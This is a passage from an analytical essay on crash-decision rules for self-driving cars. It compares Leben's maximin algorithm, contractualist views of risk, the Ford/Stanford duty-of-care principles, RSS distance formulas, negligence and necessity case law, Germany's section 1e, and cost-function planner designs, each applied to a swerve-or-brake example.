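Rawls also imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own position, behind what he called a veil of ignorance. Unlike Harsanyi, he thought they would follow "maximin", choosing the arrangement whose worst position is as good as possible. Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, turned this into a rule for crashes. The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each action, then takes the action whose lowest figure is highest. If two actions tie, it sets the tied figures aside and compares the next lowest. If every figure ties, it chooses at random. Leben's book *Ethics for Robots* applies his approach to other machines, such as search and rescue drones.

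In the swerve case, the lowest chance of survival is 0.60 if the car brakes and 0.75 if it swerves, so Leben's rule favours swerving, as does the expected-harm rule. If there were two cyclists riding side by side, each with a 0.25 risk of death if the car swerved, swerving would cause 0.55 expected deaths and braking 0.41, so the expected-harm rule would favour braking. Leben's rule would still favour swerving, because the lowest chance of survival if the car swerved would still be 0.75.

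Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a blog post summarising Leben's paper, gives a starker example. A car can slow down and hit four pedestrians, who would each have a 0.05 chance of survival, or swerve into a wall, which would leave its passenger with a 0.01 chance. In either case, everyone else has a 0.99 chance. Leben's rule has the car hit the pedestrians, because the worst-off person then has a 0.05 chance of survival rather than 0.01. This causes 3.81 expected deaths, compared with 1.03 for swerving.

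Leben replies that people who did not know which of the five they would be might prefer his rule, and that any rule has counterintuitive results if a car follows it consistently. The first reply is hard to believe. Someone with an equal chance of being each of the five would survive with probability 0.24 if the car slowed down and 0.79 if it swerved. It is not clear why a self-interested person would want the car to slow down. The second reply is true, but it applies to every rule, so it does not favour Leben's.

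Keeling argues in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that Rawls's reasons for maximin do not apply to crashes. Rawls was distributing primary goods, such as rights and income, which people want whatever else they want. Survival is presumably a primary good, but a probability of survival is not obviously one, so the people behind Leben's veil are choosing between gambles. Keeling also appeals to the assumption in standard expected utility theory that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer a gamble between A and C to B, as long as the chance of C is small enough. People accept such gambles when they drive to a concert at a tiny risk of death, whereas someone who followed maximin would always stay at home.

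The comparison with driving to a concert is not decisive, because the driver risks only her own prospects, while Leben's rule is supposed to be fair to different people. But Leben derives the rule from what a self-interested person would choose, so it matters whether such a person would be this cautious.

Under Leben's rule, the number of people at risk matters only when there is an exact tie, which real estimates will almost never produce. If the passenger and the four pedestrians all had a 0.05 chance of surviving a collision, the car would swerve to save the pedestrians. If the passenger's chance fell to 0.049, the car would hit the pedestrians instead. Huemer raised this difficulty about lexical priority.

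The rule also requires a complete list of the people in danger. Keeling sees no obvious reason to assume that a car will be certain how many there are. Suppose the car in the swerve case detects a 10% chance that a second cyclist is hidden behind the first, and swerving would certainly kill her if she is there. The expected-harm rule adds 0.10 to the total for swerving, making it 0.40, and still narrowly favours swerving. Leben's rule, as stated, does not cover a person who may not exist. The car brakes if it includes her, because the lowest chance of survival under swerving is then zero, but swerves if it leaves her out.

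Another problem is that maximin compares how badly off the worst-off person is under each option, but ignores whether it is the same person. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, objects that both Rawls and the utilitarians overlook whether particular individuals are better or worse off than they could have been. Suppose a pedestrian's risk of death is 0.90 if the car brakes and 0.88 if it swerves, while a cyclist's is zero if it brakes and 0.80 if it swerves. Leben's rule has the car swerve, because this raises the lowest chance of survival, the pedestrian's, from 0.10 to 0.12, even though it lowers the cyclist's from 1 to 0.20.

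Harsanyi's reasoning and Leben's are both impartial, but they can recommend opposite actions. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) explain in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that impartiality only rules out certain reasons for a choice, such as the victims' age or sex. It does not determine what the car should do, so designers have to add a decision rule. In the paper's survey, a car with faulty brakes had to hit one of two people, for example a child or an elderly person. Participants could prefer to save one of them or prefer an impartial rule, which was to choose at random, alternate or do nothing, depending on the version. Most of the support went to impartiality, and doing nothing was the most attractive impartial rule. But only one person would die either way, so the survey gives little guidance about cases like the swerve case, where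 one action is less dangerous overall.

### Prospects or outcomes

Contractualists such as Scanlon do not need a veil, because they ask whether a policy can be justified to each person. When a policy's effects are uncertain, some contractualists compare people's prospects before the outcome is known (the ex ante view), while others compare what happens to people in the end (the ex post view). On the ex post view, someone who dies can object to her death, however unlikely it was.

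In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view with an example about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. Vaccine 1 saves them all but leaves each child with a permanent limp. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of death. Vaccine 3 completely protects 999,000 children but does nothing for the other 1,000, whom doctors can already identify by their genes.

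Ex ante, Vaccine 2 is easier to justify than Vaccine 1, as long as a 0.1% risk of death is better for a child than a certain limp. Vaccine 3 is not easier to justify than Vaccine 1, because it leaves the identified children certain to die. Ex post, Vaccine 1 is the easiest to justify, because about 1,000 children will die under either Vaccine 2 or Vaccine 3, and a child who dies has a more serious complaint than a child with a limp. The ex post verdict is hard to accept, because parents who cared only about their own child would choose Vaccine 2.

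James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes the choice between the two views as a dilemma. If contractualists consider actual outcomes, they can hardly justify the risks of most public policy. A new road will probably kill somebody, and no driver's shorter journey matters as much as that person's life. But if they consider only prospects, as the ex ante view does, it is unclear how their advice differs from adding up costs and benefits. James recommends the ex ante view.

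In the software update case, the ex ante view gives a different answer from adding up expected harms, at least if each person's role is fixed. Installing the update raises each cyclist's yearly risk by 20 in a million. Declining it leaves each occupant's risk 4 in a million higher, and each pedestrian's 1.25 in a million higher, than with the update. The cyclists therefore have the strongest complaint, so on this view the company should decline the update even though it would save three lives a year.

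The ex post view favours the opposite choice. Some people will die whichever version the company uses, and an occupant who dies loses as much as a cyclist does. Scanlon allows numbers to break a tie between equally serious complaints, so on this view the company should install the update. That gives less protection to the group at greatest risk, even though the ex post view takes more account of the actual victims.

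Public health has a similar conflict. It seems right to save the greater number and also right to save the people most at risk, but a health service cannot always do both. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) traces this conflict to Geoffrey Rose's work. He finds that the ex ante view fits our intuitions in many of these cases, but doubts that it can fit all of them.

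### Identified and statistical victims

Frick's vaccines also raise the question of why it should matter that doctors know who will die. About 1,000 children die under Vaccine 2 and exactly 1,000 under Vaccine 3. The victims of Vaccine 3 are identified, while those of Vaccine 2 are statistical, meaning doctors can predict how many will die but not which ones.

Suppose the genetic test results for Vaccine 3 are in a sealed file. Until someone opens it, each child's risk is 0.1% as far as the doctors can tell. If prospects depend on what the doctors know, the vaccine is acceptable until they open the file and unacceptable afterwards, although the same children will die. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that ex ante views make irrelevant information about identity morally significant. Such views could give a car company a perverse incentive not to find out which cyclists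 use the most dangerous junctions, because an update could be easier to justify without that information.

The priority for identified victims can also be very strong. A rescue service might have to choose between saving one named person from certain death and removing a one in 10,000 risk of death from each of a million people. The second option would prevent about 100 deaths. But a comparison of individual prospects favours saving the named person, because nobody else has nearly as much at stake. Francis finds priority this strong implausible and argues that we should sometimes remove the small risk to many people instead. Francis also rejects the ex post view, because it fails to respect the separateness of persons.

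Zameska, in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, defends giving some priority to identified victims. Contractualism is about justifying conduct to actual people. An identified child certainly exists and can object, but a policy that puts unidentified people at risk might turn out to kill nobody. The argument is good where there may well be no victim, but much weaker for a large fleet, whose owner can be practically certain that somebody will die.

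*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims of risky but useful practices should receive reasonable compensation. If the company could justify the update to a cyclist by pointing to her prospects, it is hard to explain why it owes her family anything when she is killed. Suikkanen proposes a compromise that compares the harms people actually suffer but also considers the risks they have lived with. In the software update case, this would count both the deaths and the extra risk to all 100,000 cyclists, though someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

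### When the car can see who is there

In a hypothetical city of ten million people who share all road roles equally, a thousand emergencies like the swerve case happen every year. Each resident's yearly risk is 41 in a million if cars brake and 30 in a million if they swerve, so everyone would choose swerving in advance.

Then one of these emergencies happens, and the car detects a particular cyclist. She never agreed to the swerve, and, as Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls, a hypothetical contract does not bind anyone in the way a real one does. At most, the car's makers can tell her that their rule had improved her prospects before the emergency.

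Hübner and White doubt that this is enough, and compare it with the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery" of 1975. In Harris's imaginary society, everyone has a lottery number. Whenever doctors could save two or more patients with the organs of one healthy person, a computer picks a number at random, and the doctors kill the person who holds it and give the organs to the patients. People are more likely to be saved by the lottery than killed by it, so they have the same selfish reason to accept it as the city's residents have to accept swerving cars. Most people still think the killing would be wrong.

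The lottery gives us good reason to doubt that better prospects for everyone can justify every way of treating the person who loses. It is a less direct objection to the swerve, because the doctors use their victim's body to save others, whereas the swerve would save the same people even if the cyclist were not there. Someone could consistently reject the lottery and accept swerving cars. But Gogoll and Müller cannot draw this distinction, because their argument appeals to self-interest, and a selfish person cares only about her chance of dying, not about how she dies. For the same reason, they have no principled way to exempt uninvolved people.

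Frick avoids approving such lotteries by testing a policy one step at a time. The people who carry out each step must be able to justify it to everyone it affects, given what they know at that point. Drawing the number might pass this test, but killing the person whose number is drawn would not.

On risk alone, the original swerve does pass, because braking would raise the pedestrian's risk of death by 0.38, while swerving raises the cyclist's by 0.25. But suppose two pedestrians step out instead of one, and each has a 0.20 risk of death if the car brakes and 0.01 if it swerves. The totals are still 0.41 for braking and 0.30 for swerving, so the city's residents would still choose swerving in advance. However, braking now raises each pedestrian's risk by only 0.19, which is less than swerving adds to the cyclist's. If the choice is judged at the moment of the swerve, the car should brake.

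The designers knew that the software would act only after it had detected particular people, and they could have programmed it to compare those people's risks at that point. It would therefore be unconvincing if they replied that they made the only real decision years ago, with no particular people in mind, and that the car merely carries it out. Similarly, Harris's lottery would be no more acceptable if a robot surgeon carried out the operations.

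Defenders of the rule have a better reply if the same people both cycle and walk. Suppose the cyclist also crosses roads on foot, and the swerving rule has made this safer for her for years. If cars made an exception whenever someone in her position could object, everyone would lose most of that protection, including her. This gives her a reason to accept the rule, though it does not settle whether the swerve violates her rights. Someone who always cycles has no such reason, because in these emergencies the rule can only add to her risk. A city could survey how its residents travel to find out how many of them always cycle.

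## How does a rule built on the legal duty of care decide?

The last section's argument for swerving depended on comparing the pedestrian's risk with the cyclist's. A designer could avoid that comparison by having the car give each road user the care that the law requires. The car would never endanger one person in order to give another the care they are due.

Engineers at Ford and Chris Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford, have worked out a rule of this kind in detail. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel et al., 2022), they describe driving as a social contract whose terms are the traffic code and the related court decisions, jury instructions and legal defences. They argue that a car that reliably meets the resulting duty of care satisfies its makers' ethical responsibilities as well as their legal ones.

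This contract has terms set by legislatures and courts, unlike the contracts that Harsanyi and Rawls imagined. In the Stanford HAI interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes adds that drivers who keep to these terms expect to travel safely.

### The principles

Principle 0 requires the car to maintain its duty of care to every road user. The car may not breach its duty to one road user to resolve a conflict with another.

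Principle 1 allows the car to break a traffic rule only if a collision is imminent, the car has no lawful way to avoid it, obeying the rule would lead to greater harm, and breaking the rule would not breach the duty of care to anyone else. For example, a car may exceed the speed limit to get out of the way of an oncoming vehicle if braking would not prevent the crash. D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm, regardless of severity, so the comparison of harms depends only on whether there will be a collision.

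Principle 2A requires the car to obey explicit traffic rules unless Principle 1 applies. The car may not speed just because human drivers do. One advantage is that a government can change how the cars drive by changing a speed limit. A developer who thinks a rule holds up traffic without improving safety should raise this with regulators.

Principle 2B covers rules that call for judgement, such as those containing the words "when safe to do so". Under these rules, the car may choose a manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is not unreasonable. For example, if the code lets drivers cross into the opposite lane to get round an obstruction, the car may treat a double-parked van as an obstruction.

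### From principles to a path

A car's motion planner is the software that chooses its path over roughly the next ten seconds. D'Amato and colleagues translate the principles into three zones around the car, called envelopes. The outermost is the comfort envelope. If other road users stay outside it, the car can respond to them without braking or turning uncomfortably hard. The duty-of-care envelope lies inside it and marks the smallest distance from other people and objects that still satisfies the duty. The collision envelope is the car's outline plus a small margin for sensing errors. The zones can grow with speed or in bad weather, and can differ for pedestrians and vehicles.

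Normally, the planner keeps everyone outside the comfort envelope. If it can't, it gives up some comfort but keeps everyone outside the duty-of-care envelope and obeys the traffic code. Someone who enters the duty-of-care envelope, or is about to, becomes what D'Amato and colleagues call the imminent hazard. If the planner predicts no collision, the car restores its distance from the hazard within a reasonable time, without breaking the code or letting anyone else into the duty-of-care envelope.

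If the planner does predict a collision, it looks for a path in this order:

1. The car avoids the collision, keeps everyone outside the duty-of-care envelope and obeys the traffic code.
2. The car avoids the collision and obeys the code, but keeps only people other than the imminent hazard outside the envelope.
3. The car avoids the collision by breaking the code. It still keeps everyone else outside the envelope, and by the end of the path it is driving lawfully again or has reached a safe state.
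4. The car brakes and steers as hard as it can to lessen the collision, while still keeping everyone else outside the envelope.

The protection for everyone else stays in place throughout. If the car's sensors fail during an emergency, the planner assumes the hazard is still there and follows the same requirements as closely as it can.

D'Amato and colleagues illustrate this with a pedestrian who suddenly enters a two-lane road divided by a double yellow line. In their first scenario, nobody else is on the road. The car would hit the pedestrian even if it braked fully in its lane, so no lawful path avoids a collision. It can cross the yellow line and return to its lane without endangering anyone, so it takes the third option and swerves.

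In the second scenario, another road user is approaching in the opposite lane. Crossing the line would bring that road user inside the duty-of-care envelope, which rules out the third option. The car takes the fourth option and brakes as hard as possible in its own lane, even though it will hit the pedestrian.

### The swerve case

The swerve case, with a cyclist in the next lane, works like the second scenario. Swerving would bring her inside the envelope, so the car brakes in its lane. Expected deaths are 0.41 for braking and 0.30 for swerving, but the planner never calculates either total.

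The car would still brake if the difference were much larger. Suppose that swerving took the car too close to the cyclist but had only a 0.01 chance of killing her. Swerving would then cause 0.06 expected deaths. Braking would spare the cyclist that risk but leave the pedestrian's risk 0.38 higher than if the car swerved.

D'Amato and colleagues concede that their principles "do not guarantee optimal outcomes", but they think the public may trust cars that respect each person's rights more than cars that weigh one person's worth against another's. The rule also limits a crash to the people already involved. Gerdes adds that nobody can know how road users will react or what a particular impact will do, so he considers it practically impossible to calculate harm instantly.

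The rule needs less information than the expected-harm rule, because the planner has to predict whether a path will bring the car too close to somebody, but not how likely that person is to die. This is an advantage if Davnall is right about how little a car can know in an emergency. It is a weaker reason to prefer the rule when the car's estimates are rough but still clearly show that one option is much less dangerous.

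D'Amato and colleagues also cite Thomson's 1985 article on the trolley problem in support. Her view at that time fits Principle 0 poorly, because she thought that a passer-by may turn the trolley. Her stricter view from 2008 is closer to it, but even then she thought that a driver should turn.

### How large should the envelope be?

D'Amato and colleagues say what should determine the duty-of-care envelope, including the car's grip and what other road users can reasonably expect, but they give no distances. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, does provide formulas. Its aim is a set of rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. The safe distance behind another vehicle is

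d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2c

where v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ is the speed of the vehicle in front and ρ is the response time of the car behind. The formula assumes the worst. During the response time, the car behind accelerates at *a*. It then brakes at only *b*, while the vehicle in front brakes at *c*, the hardest it can.

Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, *a* is 2 m/s² and *c* is 8 m/s². If an engineer assumes that the car behind brakes at 4 m/s², the safe distance is about 40 metres. Assuming 6 m/s² instead nearly halves the distance, to 22 metres.

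Under RSS, a car must also avoid a collision that someone else's bad driving would cause, if it can do so while keeping its safe distance from other road users. In the swerve case, the car again has to brake. RSS does not specifically address conflicts between avoiding harm and obeying the traffic code, such as the case of the empty road with the double yellow line.

According to D'Amato and colleagues, the RSS following distance is considerably longer than the duty of care requires, because it is meant to guarantee that the car can avoid a collision. They warn that too large a safety envelope can rule out a safe manoeuvre. For example, a car that must stay three metres from every cyclist may brake and hit a pedestrian when it could have steered between the pedestrian and a cyclist.

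Choosing the size of the envelope therefore means trading risk to some people against risk to others. Suppose that in a hundred emergencies, a car that must stay 1.5 metres from cyclists can steer clear of the pedestrian 30 times, and a car that must stay one metre away can do so 50 times. In each of the extra 20 cases, the pedestrian's risk of death falls by 0.38 and a cyclist's rises by 0.05. Leaving passengers aside, the smaller envelope prevents 7.6 expected pedestrian deaths and adds one expected cyclist death. An engineer who knows these figures and chooses one metre has exposed cyclists to more danger in order to protect pedestrians, even though the planner will never compare the two risks.

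### People who are already in danger

Gerdes says that the car should resolve a conflict with whoever created that conflict. This resembles Kauppinen's view that people responsible for a danger should bear it. But the planner does not check who was responsible. A person can become the imminent hazard through their own mistake, an accident such as a falling tree, or the car's failure to keep its distance.

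If an automated car's sensors detect a pedestrian too late for it to stop, she becomes the imminent hazard, even if she is lawfully using a crossing. If a cyclist is in the next lane, the car must brake and hit the pedestrian, just as it would if she had run out while looking at her phone. Gerdes suggests that people who follow the rules will come to see that they have nothing to fear from automated cars, but this pedestrian followed the rules too. In effect, the planner protects anyone who was not in the car's way to begin with, which is close to Hübner and White's first definition of an uninvolved person. That makes the rule easier to program than Kauppinen's, since the car does not have to judge fault, but it removes part of Gerdes's reason for the rule.

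The rule also gives little help once two people are in danger. Suppose two pedestrians step out from opposite kerbs and the car cannot stop in time. If it keeps to the left of its lane, it has a 0.40 chance of killing one of them. If it keeps to the right, it has a 0.10 chance of killing the other. Both pedestrians are imminent hazards, so neither path endangers anyone new. Both paths also end in a collision, and D'Amato and colleagues count all collisions as equally harmful. The instruction to lessen the collision favours a lower speed, but it gives no basis for choosing between the two people.

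Almost every account discussed so far would support taking the right-hand path. An engineer could add a requirement that the car minimise expected harm among the people already in danger, as Hübner and White propose. This would not conflict with the ban on endangering others, but the car would then need the estimates of harm that Gerdes thinks it cannot make.

### Does the law weigh harms?

Principle 0 protects only a duty to take reasonable care, and on one influential account, taking reasonable care consists of weighing harms. The principle therefore may not ban weighing one person's harm against another's, although it appears to.

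In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand considered whether a barge owner had been careless to leave a barge unattended in New York Harbor, where it broke loose and sank. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Under the Hand formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L. If the precaution would make the accident less likely but not prevent it, P is the reduction in the accident's probability.

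An engineer could use this formula to set the duty-of-care envelope for overtaking a cyclist. A wider gap is safer, but the car has to wait longer for room to pass. With invented risks and delays, and the US government's 2015 values for time and life, the comparison looks like this:

| Change in the gap | Extra wait | Burden (B) | Reduction in the risk of death (P) | P × L | Does the duty require it? |
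|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 m to 1.5 m | 10 seconds | 3.7 cents | 8 in a billion | 7.5 cents | Yes |
| From 1.5 m to 2 m | 10 seconds | 3.7 cents | 1 in a billion | 0.9 cents | No |

The envelope should therefore be 1.5 metres. The formula compares the passenger's burden with the cyclist's risk as if both fell on the same person, so it aggregates across people before Principle 0 can protect anyone.

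The Hand formula can even favour swerving if we treat the swerve as a precaution for the pedestrian's benefit. Swerving lowers his risk of death by 0.38. Its burden includes the danger it creates for others, which is 0.25 for the cyclist and 0.02 for the passenger. Since the total of 0.27 is less than 0.38, a driver who failed to swerve would be negligent towards the pedestrian. Used this way, the formula gives the same answer as the expected-harm rule.

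Courts do not have to use it this way, and juries rarely multiply anything. D'Amato and colleagues quote California's standard jury instruction, under which drivers must use reasonable care, keep a lookout and control their speed. According to the accompanying notes, ordinary care can include swerving if that would be a reasonable way to avoid a collision. A jury could decide that steering at a cyclist is never reasonable, or that it sometimes is.

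Some judges have more openly rejected weighing a risk against the burden of preventing it. In the English case *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and injured a woman in the road. Players had hit a ball that far only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club was not negligent. But Lord Reid said that if the risk had been substantial, the difficulty of preventing it would have been no excuse, and the club should not have played cricket there. An envelope based on his approach would limit the risk to each cyclist, however long it delayed passengers. The engineer would then have to decide how much risk is substantial, which is again the problem of where to place a threshold.

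### A wrong to a particular person

Lawyers also disagree about whether negligence is a failure to limit the total cost of accidents or a wrong done to a particular person. The best-known case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Two railway guards helping a man board a moving train knocked a package from his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded. The blast knocked over scales further along the platform, and they injured Helen Palsgraf.

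New York's highest court ruled against Palsgraf by four votes to three. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the guards might have been careless towards the man with the package but had not wronged her, because nobody could have foreseen any danger to her. He quoted the maxim that "negligence in the air, so to speak, will not do". Judge William Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes the world at large a duty to avoid unreasonably dangerous acts.

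John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky defend a version of Cardozo's view in *Recognizing Wrongs* (2020). They think that tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, sets out how people must treat each other and lets victims seek redress from whoever wronged them. The duty of care in negligence is therefore a directed duty. If a company wrongs the cyclist by steering a car at her, it cannot answer her claim by pointing to the pedestrian it saved, because her claim does not depend on the total harm.

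This fits Principle 0 much better than the Hand formula does. It would also explain why Gerdes expects a manufacturer to face significant liability if its car took one life to save five. But it only settles whose complaint counts, and the court must still decide how much care the company owed the cyclist. Unlike Palsgraf, she was in obvious danger, so the company plainly owed her a duty. Whether the swerve breached that duty depends on what a reasonable driver would do, and a jury might think a reasonable driver would consider the pedestrian's danger.

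The pedestrian could also sue if the car brakes. He would argue that reasonable care towards him included swerving, as the notes to the Californian instruction allow. On Goldberg and Zipursky's view, the court must take his claim as seriously as the cyclist's. To reject it, the court would have to hold that care for one person never includes endangering another. This is Principle 0, but it does not follow merely from the duties being owed to individuals.

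### Necessity

D'Amato and colleagues justify Principle 1 with the defence of necessity. A defendant who uses it admits breaking the law but argues there was no reasonable alternative. They cite a 1987 Californian case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, in which the judge remarked that nobody has to bleed to death to obey the speed limit.

The details vary by state. Under Florida's standard jury instructions, the danger must be real and imminent, and the defendant must not have caused it intentionally. The harm avoided must also outweigh the harm caused, so the defence requires weighing harms. This is easy in scenario 1, because crossing an empty lane harms nobody. In the swerve case, a lawyer for the company could argue that the car reduced the pedestrian's risk by 0.38 and increased everybody else's by only 0.27. D'Amato and colleagues avoid this argument by adopting what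 they call a strict interpretation of the duty of care, so Principle 0 may be stricter than the law they derive it from.

A defence to a criminal charge does not always defeat a claim for compensation. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a steamship's crew kept the ship tied to a dock during a storm, and it battered the dock. Minnesota's highest court found that the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay for the damage. By analogy, the law might permit a company to have its cars swerve but require it to compensate any cyclist they hit. The analogy is imperfect, because money can fully make up for a damaged dock but not for a death.

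Courts are much less willing to accept necessity as an excuse for killing. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), English judges convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy, although they might otherwise have starved. Kant also held that killing an innocent person to save oneself is wrong, but he thought punishing it was pointless because no penalty could be worse than the death the killer was trying to escape. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, a conference paper that applies Kant's legal philosophy to machines, concludes that he would have rejected a general legal defence of choosing the lesser evil.

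The paper shares D'Amato and colleagues' aim of building machines around legal duties, which the state may enforce, instead of contested ethical ideals. But unlike them, it argues that when two strict legal duties conflict, lawmakers must revise them until they are consistent, because enforcing contradictory duties would be unjust. If the duties to the pedestrian and the cyclist really conflict, the engineers cannot find the answer in existing law. On this view, Principle 0 is a proposal for revising that law.

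Necessity is also a judgement about conduct that has already happened. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) discusses a case that the German lawyer Hans Welzel invented in 1951. A runaway freight car is about to hit a passenger train, and a railway official diverts it onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel argued that the official was not culpable. Kirchmair warns against treating this conclusion as an instruction for software, because a decision not to blame one person in an emergency does not show what a lawmaker should require of every car in advance.

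### The German rules

Germany has tried to write such requirements. The transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), and its report was the basis for a 2021 law on autonomous driving. That law added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act, requiring each autonomous car to have a system for avoiding accidents.

| Issue | Ethics Commission (2017) | Section 1e (2021) |
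|---|---|---|
| Choosing between people by age, sex or other personal features | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Human life against property | Life comes first | Life comes first |
| Reducing injuries | General programming to reduce their number may be justifiable | The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm |
| Offsetting one victim against another | Forbidden | Not mentioned |
| Sacrificing people who are not involved | Forbidden to those who help create the risks of traffic | Not mentioned |

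The commission's rule 9 bans offsetting victims but allows programming that reduces the number of injuries. These are hard to reconcile, and Kirchmair reports that the members could not agree on a consistent explanation. Part of the difficulty was a ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground. In TUM's interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a commission member explains that the passengers on such a plane are identifiable, whereas nobody knows who the victims of a general driving program will be.

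The commission considered that such a program might be justified if it reduced every road user's risk equally. The software update fails this test because it doubles the risk to cyclists. A swerving rule could pass in a city where everyone took each role on the road equally often. But the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It was more willing to consider minimising casualties when all the possible victims were already in danger, a case that D'Amato and colleagues leave open.

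Rule 9 forbids the swerve if the cyclist is not involved. If taking part in traffic makes her involved, the answer is unclear, especially since the commission refers to the number of injuries, not to small differences in probability.

Section 1e is less restrictive. It forbids the car from favouring the cyclist because she is younger, but it neither requires nor forbids saving the greater number. A manufacturer could argue that swerving reduces expected harm, as the first requirement seems to demand. A critic could reply that the constitution's protection of human dignity still forbids the swerve, since most German legal scholars read that protection as a ban on offsetting lives. Under a 2022 decree, the car also may not prioritise protecting its occupants over protecting other people, but the decree does not specify how to choose between two people outside the car.

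Kirchmair thinks this gap makes the law a poor model for other countries. He argues that the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights does not forbid a car to save the greater number, and points to surveys in which most people favour doing so. In a later book, Kirchmair and the philosopher Norbert Paulo cite a study in which 81.6% of participants still wanted to save more lives when they could choose equal treatment instead. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, disputes this finding. He reports that the study's supplementary material reverses the figures, with 81.6% choosing equal treatment and 17.9% the greater number. If he is right, people's preferences depend heavily on whether the survey offers equal treatment as an option.

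Hölzer works for Mercedes-Benz on the ethics of automated driving, though he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate. He argues that swerving can meet section 1e's requirement to reduce harm only if the car can predict the result well enough. He finds a similar demand in a United Nations regulation that permits evasive action only if it is at least as safe as braking, causes no collision with other road users in the car's path and does not force another vehicle to brake harder than it can manage. He thinks cars should brake by default until they can handle the uncertainty.

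In the swerve case, the car does not swerve under either Hölzer's default or Principle 0, but the reasons differ. Hölzer could eventually accept swerving if sensors improved. Under Principle 0, better sensors would only confirm that the cyclist was there, so the car still would not swerve. The two may also differ on the empty road with the double yellow line. D'Amato and colleagues would have the car cross the line, while Hölzer would want good evidence that crossing was safe before giving up the default.

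An Act of 12 May 2026 amended both Germany's Road Traffic Act (Gesetze im Internet, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909) and the 2022 decree (Gesetze im Internet, *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*, 2022). *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) that same month, states that cars that need no human supervision may operate only in areas that the authorities have approved. The briefing adds that Germany has not yet introduced such cars in significant numbers, so regulators and courts have had little occasion to decide what section 1e requires when a car can avoid one person only by endangering another.

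## Can a cost function be made to respect duties?

The Ford and Stanford planner protects the cyclist by never comparing her risk with the pedestrian's. Many other planners compare risks using a cost function, a formula that assigns a number to every path the car could take. The car follows the path with the lowest number. Expected harm is one possible cost function. Engineers can add terms to the function or restrict the paths it applies to, and some hope to build duties into the car this way.

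### Four designs

In a weighted-cost design, the engineer lists everything that matters, such as danger, broken traffic rules and delay, multiplies each item by a weight and adds up the results. Breaching a duty is one more item, with a large weight. This design doesn't rule out any action, so the car can always choose one.

A planner with a hard constraint first discards every path that would breach the duty, then minimises expected harm among the rest. Sometimes this leaves no path to choose from. For example, a car sliding on ice may be going to enter the cycle lane however it steers, even though the constraint forbids it. The planner then needs a fallback, such as braking as hard as possible.

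*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy used lexical priority. A rulebook is a set of ranked rules, and each possible course of events gets a score for how badly it breaks each rule. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranked rule that it breaks less badly. Lexical priority needs no fallback because the scores let the car choose even when every course of events breaks the top rule. For example, a rule against hitting people can measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so a car that cannot avoid hitting someone will slow down as much as it can.

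The last design caps the risk to each individual and discards any path that would put someone above the cap. In an emergency, this may again rule out every path. In that case, the algorithm in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) stops weighing comfort and journey time and chooses whichever path scores best on risk.

| Design | When no option satisfies it | Swerve case |
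|---|---|---|
| Weighted costs | Does not arise, because nothing is forbidden | Brake only if the cyclist's weight is above 1.44 |
| Hard constraint, then least harm | No answer without a separate fallback | Brake, if the constraint forbids steering at an uninvolved person |
| Lexical priority | Break the highest-ranked rule as little as possible | Brake, if collisions that are the car's fault rank highest |
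| Ceiling on individual risk | Drop the ceiling and minimise the cost of risk | Swerve, if the ceiling is between 0.25 and 0.40; no option satisfies a lower one |

A risk ceiling can work against the cyclist because it ignores how someone came to be at risk. A ceiling of 0.30 forbids braking, which would leave the pedestrian with a risk of 0.40, so the car has to steer at the cyclist. Ceilings protect cyclists better in ordinary driving. In an example from Geisslinger and colleagues, a car stays behind a cyclist because overtaking would exceed the ceiling, even though waiting takes longer.

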